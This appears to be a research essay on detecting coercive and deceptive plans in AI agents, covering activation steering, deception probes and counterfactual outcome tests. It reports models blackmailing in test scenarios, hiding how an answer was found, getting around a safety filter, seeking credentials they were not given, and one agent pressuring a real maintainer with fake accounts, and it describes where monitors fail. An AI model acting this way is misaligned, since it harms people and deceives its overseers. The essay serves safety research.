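Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers changed the model's activations rather than the prompt, as the instruction experiment had. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories about characters experiencing each of 171 emotions, ran the stories back through the model, and found a direction in its activations for each emotion. They then examined these directions in the blackmail scenario, using an early snapshot of the model because the released version rarely blackmails.

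The "desperate" direction first became active while the model read an email in which the executive begged a colleague to keep quiet. It became active again as the model wrote its response, and peaked as the model reasoned about having seven minutes left and decided on blackmail. Across similar scenarios, the snapshot blackmailed in 22% of runs. Steering towards "desperate" raised this rate, and steering towards "calm" lowered it.

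Pushing the model moderately toward anger increased blackmail, but pushing it strongly made it tell the entire company about the affair. Revealing the secret removed the threat that blackmail depends on, so strong anger changed the model's plan from coercion to retaliation.

The online case study *Steering blackmail through a model's emotional state* tried something similar on Gemma 3 12B, a smaller open model, and graded whether the output still made sense. Its author made a "desperate versus calm" direction from 20 pairs of sentences, each pair describing the same situation with different emotions.

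| Steering | Runs with blackmail | Coherent runs |
|---|---|---|
| Calm, double strength | 0% | 73% |
| Calm | 13% | 100% |
| None | 67% | 100% |
| Desperate | 80% | 80% |
| Desperate, double strength | 0% | 7% |
| Random directions, double strength | 0% | 0% |

The percentages fit 15 runs per condition, which would mean that blackmail fell from 10 runs to 2 under "calm" and rose to 12 under "desperate". The fall is too large to be chance. The rise of two runs could be chance, though it could hardly have been larger, since three of the outputs under "desperate" were too incoherent to contain a threat. At double strength, random directions of the same size completely ruined the output, so the effect of "calm" at that strength did not come just from disturbing the model. There was no such comparison at the lower strength.

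The same study also tested whether a probe could detect the decision to blackmail. At the end of the written reasoning, the probe could tell runs that were about to end in blackmail from those that were not, with an AUC of 0.74. It could not reliably do so at the point where the model first noticed its leverage. Steering against the probe's direction lowered the blackmail rate from 67% to between 53% and 60%, which is within the noise. Removing the direction from every layer lowered the rate to zero, but only because the model then wrote gibberish.

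The decision was therefore decodable, but the experiment did not show that the model used what the probe had found. The result is puzzling because the decision direction and the "desperate" direction had a cosine similarity of about 0.75 (identical directions would score 1). The author applied them at different layers and strengths, which may fully explain the result. With so few runs, the experiment could also have missed a real but modest effect.

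These models learned the human concept of desperation largely from text, and they use it in the blackmail scenario. But desperation is not a concept of coercion. In Anthropic's study, pushing the model toward desperation also made it cheat more on programming tasks it could not solve honestly, where there was nobody to coerce.

Steering a model towards an emotion may affect different kinds of misconduct differently. In the 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reports steering an earlier version of that model in situations where it had deleted files or taken other destructive steps without permission. Steering towards "peaceful" and "relaxed" increased destructive actions, while steering towards frustration and paranoia reduced them. The negative emotions led the model to deliberate more before acting, which made it more careful. Extra deliberation might help to prevent a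 model from deleting the wrong file, which takes no planning, but not from blackmailing someone, which takes some.

### Features for manipulation and concealment

The Mythos Preview researchers also found features that represent the conduct itself. In one episode, an early version of the model was told not to read certain database records because they contained the answer to its task. Its search was too broad and returned the answer. The model submitted that answer without saying how it had found it, and widened the stated margin of error so that the result would look "tight but not implausibly tight".

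No worrying features were active while the model wrote the search, which suggests that it found the answer by accident. After the answer appeared, features associated with cheating and privileged information became active. Features for avoiding suspicion and for strategic manipulation became active as the model chose the margin of error. The active features therefore differed between the accident and the cover-up within a single episode. But the model was also writing openly about how to avoid suspicion, and the features might have been responding to that text. Anthropic examined two such cover-ups, both rare cases from earlier versions of the model, and did not see this behaviour in the final version.

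In another case, a safety filter blocked the model from writing a risky setting into a script. The model agreed that the block was right, then left a place in the script for the user to add the setting later. Features for secrecy, evasion and policy violation were active as it wrote the comment explaining this, although the comment mentioned none of these. Yet a tool that translates activations into sentences described the workaround as a legitimate way to do the job. Anthropic concludes that the features reflected the fact that the model was getting around a check, not a belief that doing so was wrong.

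Anthropic replayed an episode in which the model had searched for login credentials it had not been given, and steered the model by suppressing or amplifying a feature for "unsafe and risky code". When the researchers suppressed the feature, the model never considered searching for credentials and worked on the task by ordinary means. When they amplified it, the model also searched less, because it more often declared the task unsafe and refused. They suggest that weak activation makes the model think of the forbidden action, while strong activation also brings up the action's bad connotations. The steering results show that the feature affects the model's choice, but that amplifying it does not increase misconduct.

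Some misconduct may not need a concept of wrongdoing. Anthropic compared the trained model with the version that had only learned to predict text, starting both from points just before a misdeed. Cheating on tasks and exceeding instructions had increased most, while deception and destructive actions had decreased slightly. In some cases, the researchers traced the change by searching the training data for the same phrases or commands, which suggested that training had directly reinforced very similar behaviour. An agent can learn a habit this way because the habit earned reward, as Calvano and colleagues' pricing programs learned to start price wars.

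### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute tests models under deliberately permissive conditions, with access to the open internet and some safety filters switched off. On 28 July, its security staff noticed unusual data transfers. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model had taken actions beyond the scope of the exercise in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations, whereas the people in the blackmail scenario were fictional.

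AISI (2026) reports that in the most serious run, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. No harm resulted. The fake accounts made one agent look like several independent people, so this was closer to manipulation than to a coercive threat. Arghire (2026) reports in *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* that Anthropic judged the model to have engaged in severe overreach and dishonesty.

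AISI then replayed the situation in a simulation. Telling the model that the target was a real person with no connection to the exercise did not lower the rate of attacks. The technical report *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) adds that the model frequently attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. The report also describes similar but less prominent results in models from other companies. Mythos 5 could thus correctly apply the concept of harming a real person when asked, but the concept had no visible effect on its actions.

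The most charitable explanation is that the model thought the maintainer was part of the exercise, but that belief probably didn't drive the attacks. The model often described the maintainer this way in its reasoning, and in August AISI was still unsure when the agent had understood that its actions were real, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). A model can hold such a belief in good faith. In separate incidents that Anthropic assessed in September 2026, testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, when a configuration error had connected it. But Järviniemi and colleagues judged that the reasons Mythos 5 gave for its conclusion were invalid. If the belief had driven the attacks, contradicting it should have reduced them. The model might have dismissed the correction as part of the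 fiction, but then it should also have answered that nobody real would be hurt.

The belief looks more like an excuse for what the model was already doing. Claude Opus 4, by contrast, blackmailed far less when it concluded that it was in a test. An email scenario about an affair looks like a test of ethics, which a model passes by behaving well, while a hacking exercise looks like a game, which it wins by getting the data.

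The model may not have considered harm while it was working. Asking whether an attack would hurt real people draws attention to the harm, whereas an agent in the middle of a technical task is mostly processing error messages and its next command. The finding that deliberation made Mythos Preview less destructive supports this explanation. It can't explain every case, because Grok 3 Beta called blackmail unethical and recommended it in the same passage. Researchers could test the explanation on Mythos 5 by asking the model mid-run, just before it acts, whether the attack would hurt real people, and checking whether it then attacks less often.

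The model may also have taken the harm into account but given it too little weight, much as the last layers of Leela's network can override a winning sacrifice that earlier layers have found. In that case, learning that the target was real should have had some effect, but perhaps one too small to notice. If the log odds of an attack were 4, a consideration that lowered them by 1 would reduce the rate only from 98% to 95%. Detecting that difference reliably would take roughly 600 runs of each kind.

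Newer Claude models attacked less often in AISI's replays, and more often wrote that they were being tested. *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (XenoSpectrum, 2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or awareness of being tested explains the drop in attacks. The method from the Sonnet 4.5 system card could help settle this. Researchers would suppress the newer models' features for fictional and fake content, rerun the replays, and count how many attacks return.

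## Detecting coercive plans from representations and from outcomes

A developer could look for coercion by probing an agent's activations or by working out how the agent's plan would affect the person it is dealing with. Probing relies on how the agent represents its own conduct. To work out the plan's effects, the developer needs to know what the agent would do if the person refused, which can't be observed when a threat succeeds because the person complies.

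### What a coercion probe takes for granted

A probe gives reliable warning of coercion only if four premises hold:

- An agent that coerces people represents coercion.
- A probe can decode this representation.
- The probe reads the representation itself and not something that usually accompanies it.
- The representation is active when the agent chooses its plan.

The board-game experiments give reason to doubt both ways of detecting coercive plans. Minimax plays forks without representing the concept of a fork. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, make the same point about discovered attacks, in which one piece moves out of another's line of fire. A tree search may play them often, yet each one could arise separately from the search, with no "discovered attack" feature for a probe to find. They think language models are unlikely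 to work exactly this way, but some other computation might produce deception with no common internal cause.

Hammersborg and Strümke's smaller chess agent played almost perfectly, although probes could barely decode whether it was in check. In the Go network Leela Zero, some channels seemed to follow a ladder step by step but had no effect on the network's judgement, so a probe trained on them would have detected a by-product. The Hex agent acted on bridges before probes could detect them, and Leela Chess Zero's network sometimes computes a winning sacrifice but plays another move. An alarm based on probes could therefore come too late, or go off for a plan the agent has rejected.

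An agent built on a language model is much more likely than a chess engine to represent coercion, because its training data includes many descriptions of blackmail. Experiments must determine whether a probe can find and use that representation, and most of the relevant ones concern deception.

### Probes for deception

Much of this work builds on a probe that Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues published in 2025. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes its design. Goldowsky-Dill's team gave a language model the same factual statement under two instructions, to pretend to be an honest person or a deceptive one, and trained a linear probe to identify the instruction from the model's activations. They left out the last five tokens (words or parts of words) of each statement so that the probe couldn't rely on whether the statement turned out to be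 true. The probe reached an AUC above 0.96 on tests in which models concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly (sandbagging).

Natarajan and colleagues trained probes with the same instructions on a different model, Gemma 2 9B, and tested them on ten datasets. The average AUC was 0.689. On sandbagging it was 0.518, barely better than guessing, and on a dataset where models are pressured to contradict facts they otherwise state correctly, it was 0.374. They then wrote instructions for 16 specific types of deception, such as bluffing and concealment. Picking the best of these probes for each dataset raised the average to 0.797, but they chose the probes after seeing the results. The best single probe averaged 0.721.

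None of the 16 types is coercion. A probe was also useful only when its type matched the test cases fairly closely. When Natarajan and colleagues generated test cases for each type, the probe made for that type beat the original probe for 12 of the 16 types but ranked among the top three for only 8.

The original probe also raised false alarms on fiction and on a truthful answer from a model playing a Boeing spokesperson. It may partly detect role-play or a departure from what the role calls for. A coercion probe could raise similar false alarms when a model writes a thriller or summarises a court case.

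Other tests have produced equally uneven results. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026), a study of Llama 3.1 8B, a probe trained on role-play had an AUC of 0.706 on insider trading.

 

Restricting the probe to directions that the researchers could interpret raised this to 0.881, but raised its AUC on sandbagging only from 0.606 to 0.662. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes an exercise in which one team had to work out which models were hiding their abilities. Deception probes gave strongly raised scores on one such model, Cedar, but in tic-tac-toe the scores tended to be higher when Cedar played correctly than when it blundered on purpose. Another model, Oak, scored no higher when it was sandbagging than when it had the password that unlocked its full abilities.

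Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, tested whether a model uses what a truth probe reads. They told Gemma 2 9B to answer factual questions deceptively and split its activations into features with a sparse autoencoder. They then ranked the features by their weight in the probe and, separately, by how strongly they affected the model's choice between "True" and "False". Only about 12% of the top features were on both lists. Removing shared features changed up to 27% of the answers, compared with 6% for features that only the probe relied on and 1% for random ones. The gap was smaller, 12.2% against 8.5%, when they chose the features on half of the data and tested them on the other half. Much, but not all, of what this probe read was therefore incidental to the answer.

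### Detecting lies instead of intentions

The strongest recent results come from probes with a narrower target. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect statements that a model believes to be false, whatever its purpose in making them. They used 163,016 transcripts, labelled mostly by whether the model contradicted something established earlier in the text. To monitor an agent, they insert a question after each step, such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" They fill in the answer "No" and compare the probe's score with its score for "Yes".

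The probes were tested on agents that had secret instructions to carry out a second, harmful task. The best probe had an AUC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best language model that read the agent's actions but not its reasoning. At a false positive rate of 1%, the best probe for one large model caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the harmful steps than a separate model reading the transcript. It also took far less compute to run. However, these agents had read a description of the harmful task, so they almost certainly represented what they were doing. An agent that drifts into coercion because coercion gets better results has no such description.

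A threat need not contain a lie, because the agent may fully intend to carry it out. A developer might still be able to detect one with the inserted question, by asking the agent whether it had threatened anyone, filling in "No", and checking whether the probe registers a lie. Hollinsworth and colleagues did not try this, and it would work only if the agent regarded what it had done as a threat.

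Another of their experiments examined when a representation is active. They trained a model to steer business customers towards a fictional company, Bird Labs, and to deny doing so. With business customers, the probe detected 94% of the false denials at a false-alarm rate of 2%. With users of the free service, whom the model treated normally, it flagged only 2% of the same denials. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that in those conversations the model may, in a sense, not believe that it has the goal. An auditor who questions an agent before release could likewise find no sign of coercion, even if the agent would later coerce someone.

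### Which examples count as deception

Researchers need known examples of deception to measure a probe's accuracy, and Smith, Chughtai and Nanda argue that the field doesn't yet have enough. An opossum that plays dead misleads predators by reflex. A poker player bluffs because of what the opponent will believe, and would act differently if he expected a different reaction. The poker program Pluribus falls between the two. Its finished strategy does not adapt to the players at the table, but training set its bluffing rate according to how opponents could respond.

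Tests of language models make this distinction even less clear. In one, the model plays a secret service agent who has to hide a security breach from the president. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered with a description of its own posture and steady voice, as if writing a story. In another, a user asks for a single letter in answer to a multiple-choice question and says that the right answer will help to build a bioweapon. Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter and then said that it had done so deliberately, which would undo any deception. Training a model to lie does not settle the matter either, because such models may not hold the beliefs they are supposed to be lying about, as *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) notes.

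Explicit threats are easier to label than hints or implicit extortion because the demand and the penalty are both in the text. Labelling is also harder when the model may be playing a ruthless character. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda recommend changing the situation and checking whether the behaviour changes with it. A developer can test a plan this way without knowing the agent's activations.

### Comparing the target's prospects

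An agent's conditional policy specifies what the agent will do after each response the target could make. To judge the policy by its outcomes, a developer can compare the best result the target can get under the policy with the best it could have gotten if the agent had stayed away. By this measure, the extorter from the earlier example harms the target and the seller helps it.

That comparison alone would also flag a rival firm that takes customers from the target by charging less. The rival makes no threat, because it charges the same price whatever the target does. A second comparison can distinguish the two cases by supposing that the agent always acts as it does when the target complies. The extorter would then leave the property alone even after a refusal, so the target could refuse and keep all 10.

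| Agent | Target's best result under the agent's policy | If the agent stayed away | If the agent always acted as it does after compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extorter | 4 | 10 | 10 |
| Seller | 12 | 10 | 18 |
| Rival firm | 7 | 10 | 7 |

Only the extorter leaves the target worse off by both comparisons. Neither comparison is enough alone. The second would count every sale as coercion, because a seller who handed over the goods regardless of payment would leave the target with 18. The developer still has to decide what "stayed away" means, so the baseline problem remains. The comparisons also flag lawful threats, such as a police officer's order to drop a gun.

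Experimenters can measure some of these effects directly. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reports experiments with people in the US, the UK and India on public policy, finance and health. It measures the outcome of manipulation (changes in what people believe and do) separately from the process (how often the model uses manipulative techniques).

Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Inter-Agent Influence*, found that outcomes can be a poor indicator of whether a threat worked. In three of their environments, one AI agent asks another, an overseer, to approve something that breaks the rules. They told the first agent to use coercion and gave it tools that could harm the overseer or put a named person at risk. This raised the approval rate by 5.7 percentage points over runs without that instruction, while telling the agent to deceive raised it by 31.2 points.

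Even the small rise is hard to attribute to threats. Claude Opus 4.6, which almost never threatened the overseer, won approval as often (18%) as Kimi K2.6, which made threats in 98% of its runs. The overseer never gave the threat as a reason in its approval messages. The runs with coercion also continued after a rejection, which gave the overseer more chances to approve. A monitor that checked only approvals would have missed most of the coercion attempts, because most of them failed.

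### Would the agent act if compliance were guaranteed?

A householder who plans to call the police if a trespasser stays also fails both comparisons, although Schelling would call her statement a warning. She differs from the extorter in why she would act. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) offer a test for this in *The Reasons that Agents Act*. An agent intends an outcome if some other action would have been just as good for the agent, had it been guaranteed to produce the same outcome. In their example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance and destroys Alice's car in the process. He intended the payment, because he would have left the garage alone if the insurer were going to pay anyway. He did not intend to destroy the car, since he would still have burned down the garage even if the car's destruction were guaranteed.

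The agent that wanted a file from a supplier valued threatening at 7.6 and asking at 2. If the supplier were certain to agree, asking would be worth 10 and the agent would ask instead. It therefore intended the threat to produce the file. The same reasoning applies to an offer of payment, so this use of the test doesn't distinguish coercion from trade.

The test is more useful when applied to the punishment. If 10% of the extorter's targets refuse, its policy earns an average of 0.9 × 6 − 0.1 × 1 = 5.3. If the same 90% were certain to pay anyway, the extorter would earn 5.4 by never destroying anything. It therefore plans the destruction only for its effect on targets' behavior.

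Suppose that getting rid of the trespasser is worth 5 to the householder, calling the police is worth −1, and 10% of trespassers stay after the warning. Her policy of calling only if the trespasser stays is worth 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 4 = 4.9. If the same 90% were certain to leave anyway, never calling would be worth only 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, so she has a reason to call that does not depend on influencing anyone.

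Ward and colleagues built on a definition from *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018). Under that definition, as they summarise it, an agent intends to bring about only the best outcome its policy could lead to. If one target in a hundred panicked and paid 10 instead of 6, the extorter would count as intending the payment of 10 but not the usual 6. Ward and colleagues' version counts both payments as intended, provided the threat causes them.

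*Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) applies the same idea to a bluff that deters an attack. The defender is usually strong but sometimes weak. It always stands its ground, because the attacker attacks only defenders who retreat. If the attacker were certain not to attack, the defender would stand its ground when strong and retreat when weak. The defender therefore intends to prevent the attack by standing its ground.

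A developer can run a version of this test without access to the agent's beliefs, by guaranteeing the outcome and observing whether the agent changes its behaviour. Ward and colleagues discuss a program that learned to play a video game in which the coin was always at the far right of the level. When researchers put the coin directly in front of the program, it ran past the coin to the end of the level, so it had not been aiming for the coin. In a similar test in Anthropic's blackmail experiment, the models stopped blackmailing when they had nothing to gain from it.

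With language models, the wording of the guarantee can change the behaviour for unrelated reasons. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. The extra sentence probably drew attention to the explosive, although the test, taken literally, implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user. A control helps rule out such effects. When GPT-4 had the goal of making a user say "banana", it stopped trying once the user had said it but continued if the user said "apple".

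An agent may also have more than one reason to act. If it wanted both the file and revenge, it might expose the secret even if the supplier were certain to comply, so a tester would have to guarantee both outcomes together.

### Deceptive proposals in Diplomacy

Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Should I Trust You?*, used counterfactual values to detect lies in Diplomacy. Their program translates a message into the moves it proposes for the recipient and promises for the sender. Cicero's value function then estimates how well each player would do under different combinations of moves. From these estimates the program calculates three numbers:

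- bait = recipient's value if both follow the proposal − recipient's value if only the sender does
- switch = recipient's value if both follow the proposal − recipient's value if the sender betrays them
- edge = sender's value from a betrayal if the recipient follows the proposal − sender's value from the same betrayal if the recipient does not

A proposal with high values for all three looks too good to be true. A small neural network uses these values and the text of the message to predict whether it should be flagged.

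The test set contained 1,000 messages between human players, 80 of which the senders had marked as lies. The program flagged 20 messages and was right about 19, a precision of 95% and a recall of 24%. Of the 61 lies it missed, 41 contained no explicit proposal for it to evaluate. A language model given the board, the message and Cicero's predicted moves caught 55% of the lies, but it flagged almost half of all messages, and less than 10% of those were lies. On a larger set of games that included Cicero as a player, the program's precision was 73%.

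A threat would look quite different. If the extorter's demand were a Diplomacy proposal, its bait would be 4 − 10 = −6, and paying would make sense only to someone who expected punishment for refusing. A threat detector could therefore look for people who accept proposals with negative bait. It would also need to calculate how much the recipient would lose if they refused and the sender retaliated, which Wongkamjan and colleagues had no reason to do. In the extortion example, that loss is 10 − 0 = 10.

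### Threats that nobody has to carry out

That number is hard to obtain because a successful threat is never carried out. If an agent threatens 1,000 people and 980 give in, its records contain 980 payments and at most 20 punishments. The more convincing its threats are, the fewer punishments the records will contain. In the entry example, the only sign in the market that a firm has deterred a rival is that nobody enters.

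Explicit threats leave a record that anyone can read. Coercion is harder to detect when it works through hints, reputation or punishments that the target has learned to expect. A developer then has to ask what the agent would have done if the target had refused.

A searching agent's tree may already contain the answer, as it contains the price war in the entry game. But the search may have discarded that branch or barely examined it, so it is safer to start a new search from the position after the refusal.

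Even a new search can mislead a developer. Unless something commits the extorter to act, it gains nothing by destroying the property after a refusal, so the search would correctly predict no punishment. But a target who believed the bluff would still have paid, so the developer also has to consider what the agent expects the target to believe.

A trained network has no such branch to inspect. For Calvano and colleagues' pricing programs, a tester can simply look up the row for a price cut in the table, or force a cut and observe the response. For a language-model agent, the tester has to simulate a refusal by copying the agent at the point where the person complied, replacing the reply with a refusal and letting the copy continue. Repeating the test with an ordinary request in place of the demand shows how much of the agent's response depends on the demand.

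Asking the agent what it would do is easier but less reliable, because what an agent writes may not match what it does, as with Tran and Yu's pricing models and Mythos 5.

The number of simulations needed to detect retaliation depends on how often the agent retaliates. If it retaliates after 5% of refusals, a tester needs 59 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. At 1%, the tester needs 299. An agent that recognises the simulation may behave better than it would with a real person.

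### Errors, costs and combinations

| | Probe for coercion | Test of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| What it misses | Coercion that the agent does not represent, or represents in an unfamiliar form | Bluffs, rare retaliation, and agents that recognise the test |
| False alarms | Fiction, role-play and hard bargaining | Lawful threats and mistakes about the baseline |
| What it needs | Access to activations and labelled examples | A copy of the agent and an estimate of the target's interests |
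| Cost per decision | A small extra calculation | Dozens or hundreds of simulated refusals |

A probe takes little compute, so a developer can run it on every decision, but most of its alarms will be false if coercion is rare enough. Suppose 100 of an agent's million decisions are coercive, and a probe catches 90% of them with false alarms on 1% of the rest. It would raise about 10,090 alarms, only 90 of them real. Running 59 simulated refusals for each alarm would take about 600,000 runs, compared with 59 million for every decision. If this second test confirmed 80% of the real cases and cleared 95% of the false alarms, 72 real cases and about 500 false ones would remain. About one alarm in eight would then be real, up from fewer than one in a hundred. The improvement would be smaller if both methods made the same mistakes, such as classifying hard but fair bargaining as coercion.

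This arrangement still misses any case the probe misses, which could be all 100 if the agent does not represent coercion at all. A developer could reduce this risk by also testing every exchange in which someone accepted a proposal with negative bait, even if the probe did not flag it. Identifying these exchanges requires an estimate of the person's interests but no simulation.

Outcome tests could also supply the labelled examples that probes lack. A developer could simulate the target's refusal in thousands of negotiations and label each one by whether the agent's policy left the target worse off and whether the agent planned the punishment only to influence the target. Sales with similar payoffs to the agent would be the non-coercive examples, so the probe could not separate the two groups by detecting hard bargaining alone. Steering the agent against the direction the probe finds would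 then test whether the agent uses it. If it does, the agent should make fewer threats but still be willing to trade.
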